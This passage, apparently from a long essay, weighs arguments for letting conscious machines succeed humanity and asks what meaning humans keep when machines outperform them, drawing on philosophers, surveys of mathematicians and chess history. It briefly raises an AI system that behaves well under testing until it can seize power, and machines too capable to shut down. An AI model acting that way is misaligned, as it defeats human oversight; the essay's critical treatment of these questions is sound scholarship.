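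The insurance argument applies only when the alternative is nothing. *Why I am not a successionist*, another online essay, accepts that it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing a successor over our descendants on the grounds that it would be "better". Similarly, agreeing to donate your heart after you die doesn't commit you to giving it up while you're healthy to a more deserving patient.

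### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to choose a successor on its merits. On the page for his podcast episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes the aim as finding what kinds of intelligence "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports a talk in New York where he argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is like a torch carrying its flame. He argued that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences that people can't imagine, we should let it.

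But if consciousness is so precious, that is a reason to keep the conscious beings who already exist as well as to add conscious machines. To justify replacing us, Faggella also has to assume that humans would get in the way, for example by using resources or holding the machines back. The claim about resources has the same weakness as Shiller's argument, because a small human population would use very little.

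In Robert Wright's interview *AI After Us* (2026), Faggella says he generally requires two traits in a worthy successor, consciousness and autopoiesis. In biology, autopoiesis is the way a living thing keeps producing and maintaining itself. Faggella uses the term more broadly, for a being that keeps developing new powers, which he calls "potentia", and new kinds of value. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, a commentator who once found such ideas persuasive, takes "potentia" to mean something like the spark of life.

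Requiring consciousness excludes a paperclip machine that feels nothing, and requiring autopoiesis excludes a machine that only sits in endless bliss. But a cruel and miserable conqueror could have both traits, so they aren't enough to make a successor worthy. The traits might also conflict. A being that constantly rebuilt itself might find that it worked as well or slightly better without consciousness, and get rid of it.

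### Could the successors feel anything?

If successors have no experiences, most of the moral case for replacement disappears. In the worked example, their 1,800 billion points become zero, and Faggella's flame goes out. The exception is the view that some things, such as getting what it wants, are good for a being whether or not it feels anything. Erler takes this view seriously and considers whether people could survive as unconscious machines with their memories and desires, but he doesn't find the necessary assumptions persuasive.

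Whether a machine could have experiences depends on what produces them. Computationalists think it is the way a system processes information, so an exact functional copy of a conscious brain would be conscious whatever it was made of. Others think the material matters. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain would not by itself produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so an ordinary computer would have almost no experience even if it perfectly simulated someone's brain. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about how a machine worked and still disagree about whether it felt anything.

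In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely computers were to have experiences. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Their median estimate was 90% that such digital minds are possible in principle. Their median estimates that someone will have created one were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures cover only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

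Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with experiences by 2050. This agreement suggests that technical knowledge makes little difference to the answer, which makes it less reassuring.

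The experts thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems like today's AI. If companies build our successors by the quickest method, they may therefore build the kind less likely to be conscious.

Conscious successors might also suffer. The experts leaned only slightly towards the view that digital minds would have good lives overall. Designers might give them pleasant lives, or the minds might learn to modify themselves, but companies might neglect their welfare or make them suffer during training. Suppose there is a 70% chance that successors are conscious and, if they are, a 60% chance that their lives go as well as planned and a 40% chance that they go equally badly, at −90 points each. The expected total is then 0.7 × (0.6 × 1,800 − 0.4 × 1,800), or 252 billion points,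 about half of what humans would have had.

### How could anyone check?

Danaher thinks we should judge artificial minds as we judge other people, by their behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's experiences directly. If artificial offspring act as though they feel, he says, we should worry no more about whether they do than about whether future humans will be zombies. But our evidence that other people are conscious goes beyond their behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case that one human is conscious, and other people have the same kind of brain and evolutionary history. Machines can also learn to talk about feelings by copying people who have them.

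The most obvious tests for consciousness are unreliable when a machine can copy what humans say about it. In 2017 Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, because they thought only a conscious being would readily grasp them. Lavazza and Vilaça note that advanced language models could easily pass unless their makers restricted what they learned. A fair test would need a machine that had never read what humans say about consciousness, but a successor meant to inherit human culture would almost certainly have read it.

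A machine's testimony has the same problem. Suppose we start out 20% confident that a system is conscious, and it then says it is. If conscious systems say so 90% of the time and unconscious ones only 10% of the time, our confidence should rise to 69%. If unconscious systems say so 80% of the time, because they have learned to talk like people, our confidence should rise only to 22%. In the worked example, replacement has a higher expected total than keeping humans only if the chance of consciousness is above 28%, even if every conscious successor is happy and we ignore the harm to living people.

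Judging whether a successor is morally better than us is harder still. If it agrees with our moral opinions, we have no reason to think it wiser, and if it disagrees, it may have noticed something we missed, as the first opponents of slavery did, or it may be wrong. It could try to convince us, but a sufficiently clever machine might be able to convince us of almost anything. Good behaviour during a trial is also weak evidence, since a system that wanted power might behave well until it could take it.

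In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommends giving AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The handover is meant to let the AI reach new values through reflection, but a test can examine only the values it has now, which makes testing harder. Lavazza and Vilaça face a similar difficulty in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon. The successors they describe would begin without some of our selfishness and aggression, but would need freedom to adapt to a changed planet, and nobody could predict what kind of society they would form.

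### Could people change their minds?

If replacement turned out to be a mistake, there might be nobody left to correct it, so even someone who fully accepts Shiller's values has reason to wait for better evidence. Take his case over 100 generations, with a 70% chance that successors would be conscious and happy and a 30% chance that they would feel nothing. Replacing humans immediately gives an expected 126,000 billion points. Suppose instead that waiting one generation would show which is true, and that humans would stay if successors would feel nothing. The expected total rises to about 140,000 billion. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the answer took 16 generations, or some 400 years. If no evidence could ever settle the question, waiting would gain nothing, but replacing humans would then mean risking the whole future on a guess.

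Some people in the industry accept the handover because they think it is inevitable, whether or not it would be good. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one. He didn't prefer that outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. If he is right about the alternatives, that is a reason to accept the handover as the lesser evil, but not a reason for people who still have a choice to want it.

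People could make the decision easier to reverse by letting artificial communities live alongside human ones for several generations before deciding the future of the species. But even a trial might be hard to undo, because people might be unable to shut down new minds that were dangerous and much more capable than they were, and shutting down conscious, harmless ones would be killing them.

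## What would be lost if humans ended and machines went on?

Suppose the last human dies peacefully in 2200 and leaves behind billions of conscious machines that live well. The extinction would be terminal but not final, because the species would have successors. Shiller would say the world had gained, because its resources would now support better lives. Many people would still feel that something had been lost, and whether they are right depends on why human extinction would be bad.

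### Three views of extinction

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts the possible answers by what they imply about Being Extinct, the state after the last human has died. Almost everyone agrees that dying out would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early. On equivalence views, extinction would be bad only for these reasons. On further-loss views, a world without humanity would also be worse in itself. On pro-extinctionist views, such a world would be better, because human suffering would be over or because people would no longer damage nature.

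Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week, by methods no human can understand, and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own ends. Equivalence theorists, further-loss theorists and pro-extinctionists would nearly all call this a horror. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, believes that birth always harms the person born, but he wants humanity to end only by people no longer having children. All three groups think the catastrophe gets worse as more people die, but they disagree about the extinction that follows. Equivalence theorists think it adds nothing to the harm of the deaths, further-loss theorists think it makes the catastrophe much worse, and pro-extinctionists think it makes the catastrophe less bad.

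Equivalence theorists and further-loss theorists disagree more sharply about a gentler case, in which a superintelligence uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this if nobody suffers or dies early. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. A further-loss theorist would call it a disaster, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did when he described a universal refusal to have children as "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

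Torres holds a qualified equivalence view, but still thinks the killing of 8 billion people would be worse than anyone can imagine. The victims might suffer even more from knowing that nobody would come after them. They might despair less if machines were to succeed them and they cared about those machines.

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres claims philosophers lack a robust framework for these questions without reviewing the literature to show it. Vilaça found 259 Google Scholar results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". This is weak evidence against Torres's claim, because a paper can contain both phrases without discussing the ethics of extinction, and Vilaça names no rival framework. His objection that Torres describes whole movements based on a handful of texts is stronger.

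Vilaça also asks why these three positions should be the main ones. Torres could answer that they cover every possibility, since Being Extinct must be worse than carrying on, better, or neither. Another of Vilaça's objections is that Torres gives no evidence that an all-powerful machine is likely. This doesn't matter much, because Torres doubts that it is likely and asks only how bad extinction would be if it happened.

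Torres also uses the label "digital eugenics" for the paper in which Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza proposed robot successors as a fallback, and elsewhere for people who want to do away with biology. Vilaça objects with good reason, since Lavazza and Vilaça don't propose hastening our extinction.

### What machine heirs could carry on

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. According to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them. If machines outlived them instead, the loss might be smaller. How much smaller depends on what would be lost, and Torres collects several possible answers.

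| What human extinction might end | Could machine heirs preserve it? |
|---|---|
| Happy lives in the future | Yes, if they are conscious and live well |
| Beings who can act for moral reasons | Yes, if they understand such reasons and care about them |
| Unfinished work, such as a complete theory of the universe | Yes, though a theory may be worth little if nobody is conscious of understanding it |
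| Art and knowledge | They could look after the museums and libraries, and add to them |
| The memory of people who have died | Yes, if keeping records counts as remembering |
| Human activities, such as singing and family celebrations | No, though they might have activities of their own |

The loss in the first row is usually the largest. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and an average life of 100 years, 500 trillion more people could live. That is 62,500 times the 8 billion alive today. People who reason this way think the deaths of everyone now alive would be a small part of what makes extinction bad. But happy machines could replace all the future happiness that would be lost, so someone who objects to Being Extinct only because of that loss has little reason to object to successors who are just as happy.

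The last row is the hardest for machines to fill, and *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) helps explain why people care about it. "Afterlife" here means the survival of other people after one's own death. Suppose you will live out your life normally, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. Most people would mind, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, so they evidently care about things they will never experience. Few would decide whether it was bad news by adding up the joys and miseries the asteroid would prevent, so they evidently care about more than getting the best total.

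Scheffler thinks most of us would instead feel deep dismay, because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. As with universal infertility, many people would also lose interest in work whose benefits lie far in the future, such as cancer research.

Machine heirs would save some of these projects. A physicist could hope they would finish her theory, but a cancer researcher's work would cure nobody, since machines don't get cancer. A composer's hopes would depend on whether machines could enjoy her music. Someone who spends his life keeping a village choir going might take no comfort in a choir of machines.

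The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that people would lose interest in things they value for their own sake. A person can enjoy playing the piano without thinking about posterity. Scheffler claims to speak only for people who share the attitudes he describes, however many they are. His argument also concerns what matters to people while they are alive. It gives them a strong reason to want human descendants, but it doesn't show that the world would be worse after humans were gone, with no one left to care.

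### Does humanity have value of its own?

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity.

The second reason, unlike the first, explains why most people would prefer a trillion people to live over thousands of generations rather than all at once, followed by nobody. If only the number of happy lives mattered, the choice would make no difference. Frick can agree with most people here, because cherishing a thing doesn't commit anyone to making more of it. People who value the Great Sphinx, for example, want to preserve it, not build more like it.

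In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die and need replacing. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow. Frick's view therefore requires new people, though not as many as possible.

It is less clear whether machines could count as new trees. Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's list of the qualities that make humanity special, which includes language, rational thought, a sense of history, sensitivity to moral reasons, and art. Machines might have all of these, but that wouldn't show that they could replace us without loss. A painting may be valuable because it is beautiful, but a museum that burned it would lose something even if it hung a more beautiful one in its place. If humanity is valuable in the same way, our disappearance could be a loss even if our successors were better than us.

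Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against giving humanity any value beyond the welfare of the people in it. Suppose 100 billion more people will live, and each life scores 1 point if it is barely worth living or −1 if it is barely not worth living. If all the lives are good, humanity's survival is better than its extinction, and if all are bad, survival is presumably worse. Anyone who believes humanity has additional value has to say how many of the lives must be bad before extinction becomes better.

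If humanity's survival is worth 20 billion points in itself, carrying on is better until there are 60 billion bad lives and 40 billion good ones. But nothing seems to justify choosing 20 billion rather than 5 billion or 50 billion. A defender could say that humanity has its extra value only when total welfare isn't negative. Then the extra value would make a difference only when good and bad lives were exactly tied, which hardly fits how grandly defenders describe it.

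A defender could also say that some futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Similarly, neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't have changed that. Fanciullo replies that the defender still has to say where futures stop being hard to compare with extinction and become plainly worse. He argues that we have no principled way to weigh the additional value, but concedes that he hasn't proved it doesn't exist.

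This vagueness weakens the view less than it seems to, because people face it whenever they weigh two different things they value. A city council can't say exactly how many hospital beds a medieval cathedral is worth, but it can know that it would be wrong to demolish the cathedral to pay for one bed, or to keep it while thousands died for lack of beds. Adding up welfare looks precise in the earlier example only because the example supplies the points. If such a sum counts artificial lives equally, it implies that the death of the last human would be no loss as long as the machines were happy enough. People who find that unbelievable have a reason to accept some vagueness about what humanity is worth.

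### What is humanity, and could machines continue it?

Whether humanity continues depends on what we mean by humanity, which might be a species, a set of people, a shared history or a set of capacities. To compare these answers, suppose a virus makes everyone infertile. Some people upload their minds to computers, and the uploads build new artificial minds, teach them human history and leave them the libraries. The last person with a biological body dies in 2110. The last upload shuts down in 2400, but the artificial minds go on writing music and doing physics.

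| If humanity is | After 2110, with uploads and heirs | After 2400, with only heirs |
|---|---|---|
| A species | Extinct | Extinct |
| A set of people | Surviving, if the uploads are the same people | Extinct |
| A shared history | Surviving | Surviving |
| A set of capacities | Surviving, if the machines really have them | Surviving, on the same condition |

None of the answers is satisfactory by itself. Finneron-Burns tests the first by imagining a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but science, art and complex language would end, and many people would say that humanity had ended too. A set of people can't be the whole answer, since nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years and nobody will call that extinction. The set has to admit new members, and the other three answers are competing rules for admitting them.

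Shared history is a better account of what humanity is. Frick imagines generations of humans who don't know that anyone came before them, so each has to start from scratch. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone. Yet shared history could hardly be enough on its own, because an unconscious archive might preserve it perfectly. Defining humanity by its capacities includes too much. If we died out and the descendants of octopuses learned to reason and write poetry, it would be odd to say that humanity had returned.

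Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, which combines several of the answers. By that definition, humanity would end in 2110, and it would also end if a catastrophe left one man and one woman just able to stay alive, or if everyone lived wretchedly under a world dictatorship. This last result is hard to accept, because the dictator's victims would surely still be humanity and would need help all the more.

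She goes too far when she also concludes that it would be no better for intelligent machines to continue without humans than for nobody to continue at all. If the heirs in the example are conscious and enjoy their lives, their world contains a great deal of value. Someone who believes that humanity ended in 2110 can still be glad that the machines survived.

### Is it prejudice to side with humans?

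Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition partly because people feel kinship with their own species. Larry Page of Google thought that feeling was a prejudice. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Page and Musk argued at one of Musk's birthday parties in the 2010s about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Musk said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental, since a conscious machine would be just as valuable. He accused Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

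The charge would be fair if Musk thought a machine's pain mattered less because the machine was made of silicon. But someone can want humans to survive without believing that, just as a woman can want the Welsh language to survive without thinking that Welsh speakers matter more than anyone else. Page's argument shows at most that conscious machines would have the same moral status as humans, which wouldn't require humans to let machines replace them. Musk's position has since become less clear, as his 2026 remarks about humanity as a "biological bootloader" suggest.

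Bernard Williams gave a fuller answer to the charge in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, three years after his death. In his view, the universe has no point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Humans are important to us, and he thinks we can act on that without being important to the universe.

Williams also denies that favouring humans is like racism or sexism. Racists usually feel they need a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, because "he's white" doesn't sound like a reason for anything. But "she's a human being" seems a perfectly good reason to rescue someone, without any claim about what humans can do.

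Williams then imagines that aliens arrive who are wiser and fairer than we are and have good impartial reasons to think the world would go better without us. Some humans might weigh the aliens' arguments and agree to help. Williams thinks it would be fitting to ask those people, "Which side are you on?" The case of better artificial minds is very similar, except that humans would have built them.

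The philosopher Peter Singer replied that everyone has heard that question before. People ask it in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. Some racists don't bother with theories about intelligence and simply say that their own people come first. This kind of loyalty has helped to excuse slavery, conquest and genocide, and the people who felt it were often sincere.

Singer's reply shows that loyalty can't justify everything people do in its name, but it doesn't show that loyalty is always wrong. Slaveholders stood by their own kind to keep power over others, whereas the humans in Williams's story only want the aliens to leave them alive. A small nation that resists annexation by a richer and better-governed neighbour is not being racist, although it would be if it then enslaved the neighbour's citizens. Williams's argument is therefore a good defence of refusing to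 be replaced, but not of mistreating conscious machines.

### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends a similar loyalty in her essay *Why I am not a successionist*. She grants that it would be hard to justify the view that only biological humans have value, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask her to do much the same to humanity.

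Panickssery accepts gradual change in humanity if each generation gives rise to the next and approves of it, as more or less happened when apes evolved into us. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She also values every generation for its own sake, not merely as a step towards better ones.

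The best reply in the debate that followed on the online forum LessWrong was that people can have a preference without endorsing it. Panickssery says that biology hardwired hers. One commenter answered that biology had also given him a desire to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. The fact that a preference is inborn therefore doesn't settle whether people should keep it.

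This defeats the appeal to biology, but love for one's family passes the further test, because most people who think carefully about that love are glad to have it, and it needn't harm anyone else. A preference for humans could pass too, as long as people can act on it without wronging other minds.

Another commenter asked what Panickssery means by her "kind". He argued that if she is content for her grandchildren to replace her, she already accepts succession and is only disputing the terms. But grandchildren don't usually replace their grandparents in the sense that worries her, because they are born while the older generation is still alive, and nobody dies to make room for them. His question about kinds is harder to answer. Parents who adopt a child love her as their own, so kinship can't be only a matter of genes. If people lived with artificial minds for generations and came to love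 them, they might think of them as family, and Panickssery's argument would then be a reason to protect those minds too.

### How much may humans keep for themselves?

Partiality is easy to defend when nobody loses by it, but keeping humanity going might use resources that could support better-off minds. The philosopher Toby Handfield expects our descendants to face a similar and possibly tragic conflict between partial duties to live on and an impartial duty to end the species.

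In the worked example of Shiller's argument, a human life scores 50 points and an artificial life 90, and each human uses as many resources as two artificial beings. Keeping one human therefore means giving up 180 points to gain 50. By this arithmetic, someone who gives human welfare three times as much weight as artificial welfare would still keep no humans, and someone who gives it more than 3.6 times as much would keep the whole planet for humans.

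Frick's idea of final value has less extreme implications. Even a little value of this kind would justify keeping 10 million humans. Keeping 10 billion humans and no machines would mean giving up 1,300 billion points per generation, which is much harder to defend on the same grounds. If humanity is valuable in the way a great painting is, that is a reason to make sure it survives and flourishes, but not to have as many humans as possible.

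It also matters whether the better-off minds exist yet. If people decide not to build them, nobody misses the 90 points. Similarly, a couple who could have a happy fourth child do no wrong by stopping at three. Even if the lost happiness is a reason to build these minds, as Shiller thinks, it is a weak reason for living people to give up their homes or their hope of grandchildren.

If 20 billion conscious machines already exist, humans can harm them by taking things from them. A mother may pay for her own son's piano lessons while other children have none, but she may not steal another child's dinner to do it. Similarly, humans may rightly refuse to die out and may keep a fair share of the Earth, even if machines would get more happiness out of it. But they may not shut down harmless machines to make room for more people, or keep them in misery to make human lives more comfortable. People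 who want a mostly human future therefore have a strong reason to choose it before anyone builds such minds, while doing so takes nothing from anyone.

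## What would people live for if machines outdid them?

Suppose humans live long, comfortable lives, but machines grow food, run hospitals and prove theorems better than any person can. People might then lose three things: being needed, being the first to achieve something, and steering their own future. Any of these losses can happen without the others.

A surgeon's patients need her because they would die without her. If she invents an operation, she achieves something no one has done before, and when she votes on how her country runs its hospitals, she helps steer it. If a robot operates better than she does, her patients no longer need her. If it also invents better operations, she will probably never be the first to invent one, but she can still help steer her country by voting.

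A generous income could replace a surgeon's pay, but it wouldn't make anyone need her. Most people would lose little by never being the first to discover something, since only about one person in 900 works full-time as a researcher. Comfort would make up far less for losing control over humanity's future, because whoever has that control also decides whether people stay comfortable.

If machines could do all human work, having a job would not prove that anyone needed the worker. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* cites the economist Pascual Restrepo, who finds that wages would then depend on what it would cost a computer to do the same job. If a computer can do an hour's bookkeeping for 20 cents, no employer has a business reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. People who still want to be needed will have to look outside the economy.

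### Purposes in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what the point of human existence would be if superintelligence turned out well. He calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that human effort would no longer serve any practical purpose.

Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of *Deep Utopia* that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do the paid work, and Bostrom thinks people could live well if they learned to value hobbies, conversation, art, sport and nature. Under deep redundancy, even the things people do to improve themselves lose their practical point. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition muscles overnight, or to study if a machine could edit new skills into the brain.

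Some purposes survive even this, because they depend on who does the activity. Bostrom's examples in The Independent include caring for a loved one, making a gift by hand and climbing Everest. A machine could knit a better scarf than a boy's grandmother, but it wouldn't be a scarf she had made. Likewise, a tourist who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter hasn't climbed it.

According to Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, Bostrom finds purpose mainly in social ties. These ties may be less secure than they look. The boy wants his grandmother's scarf because he loves her, but if he had grown up with artificial companions who were funnier and never tired, he might care less about her and the scarf. As more people came to prefer artificial friends, those who still wanted human friends would also have fewer to choose from. Promises are a more secure source of purpose.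 If a man has promised to visit his mother every Sunday, he doesn't keep his word by sending a robot, even if she enjoys its company more.

Machines could also set people challenges that stretched their abilities, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". He thinks that intense pleasure and experiences of great beauty might make up for any remaining lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so readers can't tell whether these would be enough. One reviewer quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias complains that Bostrom runs out of time and leaves the main question unanswered.

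The dispute is partly about whether a meaningful life has to produce anything. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks it must be directed towards the good in a way that creates value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that people could also direct themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it. Some lives may meet Metz's condition anyway, because human effort isn't completely redundant as long as someone cares who does something. If a scarf makes a boy happy because his grandmother knitted it, she has created value that no machine could.

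Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that advanced technology could give people the feeling of meaning directly, so boredom wouldn't be the main problem. But people could feel that their lives had meaning and be wrong. If a drug convinced a man that counting blades of grass was the most important work in the world, he would never be bored, but his friends would still have reason to pity him.

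### A life of games

John Danaher, who also proposed artificial offspring as a source of meaning, wants people to make more of pursuits they choose for themselves. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the automation of work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. He worries more about machines taking over the rest of life. They could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. They could also turn people into "moral patients", who receive well-being but no longer bring about change.

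People might keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher thinks this carries practical and ethical risks. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people who lack nothing invent games and explore virtual worlds. He thinks much of what we call reality is already virtual, so he doesn't regard this as a retreat into illusion. A football title, for instance, exists only because people agree on the rules, yet winning one is a real achievement.

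Danaher has defended the utopia of games described by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but she uses a club because she wants to play golf. Even research could become a game if scientists refused to look up answers that machines already had, just as people solve crosswords without looking at the solutions.

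On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher reconstructs an objection by Christopher Yorke, who doubts that anyone could design games good enough to prevent boredom once people had no practical needs. Yorke concludes that we can't really understand what Suits's utopia would be like. Chess is some evidence against his doubt, since people have played it for well over a thousand years without exhausting it. But its players have always had other things to do, and nobody has tried living with nothing to do but play games.

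Games also lack the stakes of much ordinary work. A nurse's mistake can kill a patient, which makes nursing more important than chess. But that importance doesn't give anyone a reason to want more sick people, and a nurse who hoped for an epidemic so that she could be useful would have her priorities wrong.

A harder problem is that games give people something to achieve but don't protect them from domination by machines, which is one of the dangers Danaher himself lists. A woman could command a fleet in a virtual world and still have no say in whether the computers running it stayed on.

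### What happened to chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. According to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), the match more or less ended high-profile contests between people and machines. Professionals then began using chess programs to prepare for games against one another.

People kept playing chess after machines outdid them. According to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026), the site had 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million by early 2026. Many of them may never have returned after joining, but Longreads' *How Chess.com Became the Wild West of the Streaming World* (2023) reports more than 10 million active players on a single day in January 2023. Top players can still make money. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 at the 2025 Esports World Cup, although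 a program on an ordinary phone could beat him.

The engines probably didn't cause this boom. Scroll.in's *How the Covid-19 pandemic, a TV show and a cat bot boosted* puts Chess.com's membership at 44 million the day before Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit* in October 2020, after rapid growth during the pandemic, and at 61 million five months later. So human chess can thrive alongside better machines, but the boom doesn't show that the machines made people happier to play.

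As chess engines overtook the best humans, playing against them also became less fun and less instructive, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) suggests that top players now play more like engines than they used to. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. Seventy percent thought style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess, so that the best move in every position was known, but all of them thought surprise would still matter in games between humans.

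Losing first place to machines seems to hurt people near the top most. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the best human would face an opponent nobody could defeat. The change probably mattered less to ordinary club players, who already knew that thousands of people were better than them.

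Chess is good evidence that people can love an activity in which machines outdo them. It doesn't show how they would cope if nobody needed them for anything, because hardly anyone ever had a practical need for chess players, and most players had jobs and families that needed them. People also kept control of the game. Tournaments forbid players to consult engines, and human officials enforce the ban. If people lost the power to make such rules, they might not be able to protect the activities they loved.

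### What young mathematicians fear

Mathematics is a closer test, because machines are taking over work that some people have built their lives around. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

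The Algorithmic Bridge adds that 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more motivated. 86 respondents would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six would be very happy. According to Aaj Tak's Hindi-language report *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be an interesting and meaningful career in ten years.

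Respondents mentioned all three losses in their written answers. One feared that universities would stop needing postdocs, since AI could cost a professor a twentieth as much. Others worried that AI would beat them to a result, and some had become reluctant to share unfinished work. Another thought that accountants and administrators, rather than mathematicians, would decide the future of the subject.

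Some took the prospect calmly. One respondent quoted by Brandenberger and colleagues had found it exciting to make discoveries, but mainly wanted to know the answers and didn't mind where they came from. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians. Many of them were also optimistic, at least about the near future. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expected the joy of studying the subject to survive. Jacob Tsimerman, another new medallist, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon. The interviews took place in July, before the most dramatic results of the autumn.

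In Mint's survey *Zero-sum game?*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas describes common knowledge as the real product of mathematics and published proofs as "residue". If he is right, people would still have the work of understanding theorems even if machines proved every one. But people may need to struggle with problems to understand the answers. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks, which people can cross without touching the valley walls. Another had started asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found it harder each time to work them out alone.

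Chess players avoid this problem by banning engines from their games. Mathematicians would find a ban much harder, because other people want the results. A student who refuses to use AI may lose a job to one who publishes twice as much with it, and several respondents felt this pressure. So machines can damage an activity that people value for its own sake, even if nobody forbids the activity.

Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so the people who answered may have been unusually worried. But almost all of them answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October, and they might have been gloomier if they had answered afterwards.

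The survey can't separate the pain of being outdone from the fear of unemployment. A better test would promise the same people a salary for life and then ask whether they still wanted to do mathematics. The respondents had also spent years training for a career in discovery, which most people never do. Children who grow up with machines that prove theorems might not miss being first, just as runners today don't mind that cars are faster. The answers show that being outdone can hurt people badly during the change, but not that humanity as a whole would despair afterward.

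### Comfort without self-government

Teslo argues that even the hopeful visions common in San Francisco leave little room for self-determination. In the "handover" vision, people are well cared for but no longer direct their civilisation. Scott Alexander, for example, as Teslo reads one of his essays, would rather let a fully aligned, godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, and has found no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

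A defender of handover could reply that most people already have little say in how society is run. In an election with 100 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result. A kind machine might leave people freer than they are now to choose where to live, whom to marry and how to spend their time. For many of them, giving up their small say for that freedom would be a good exchange as long as the machine stayed kind.

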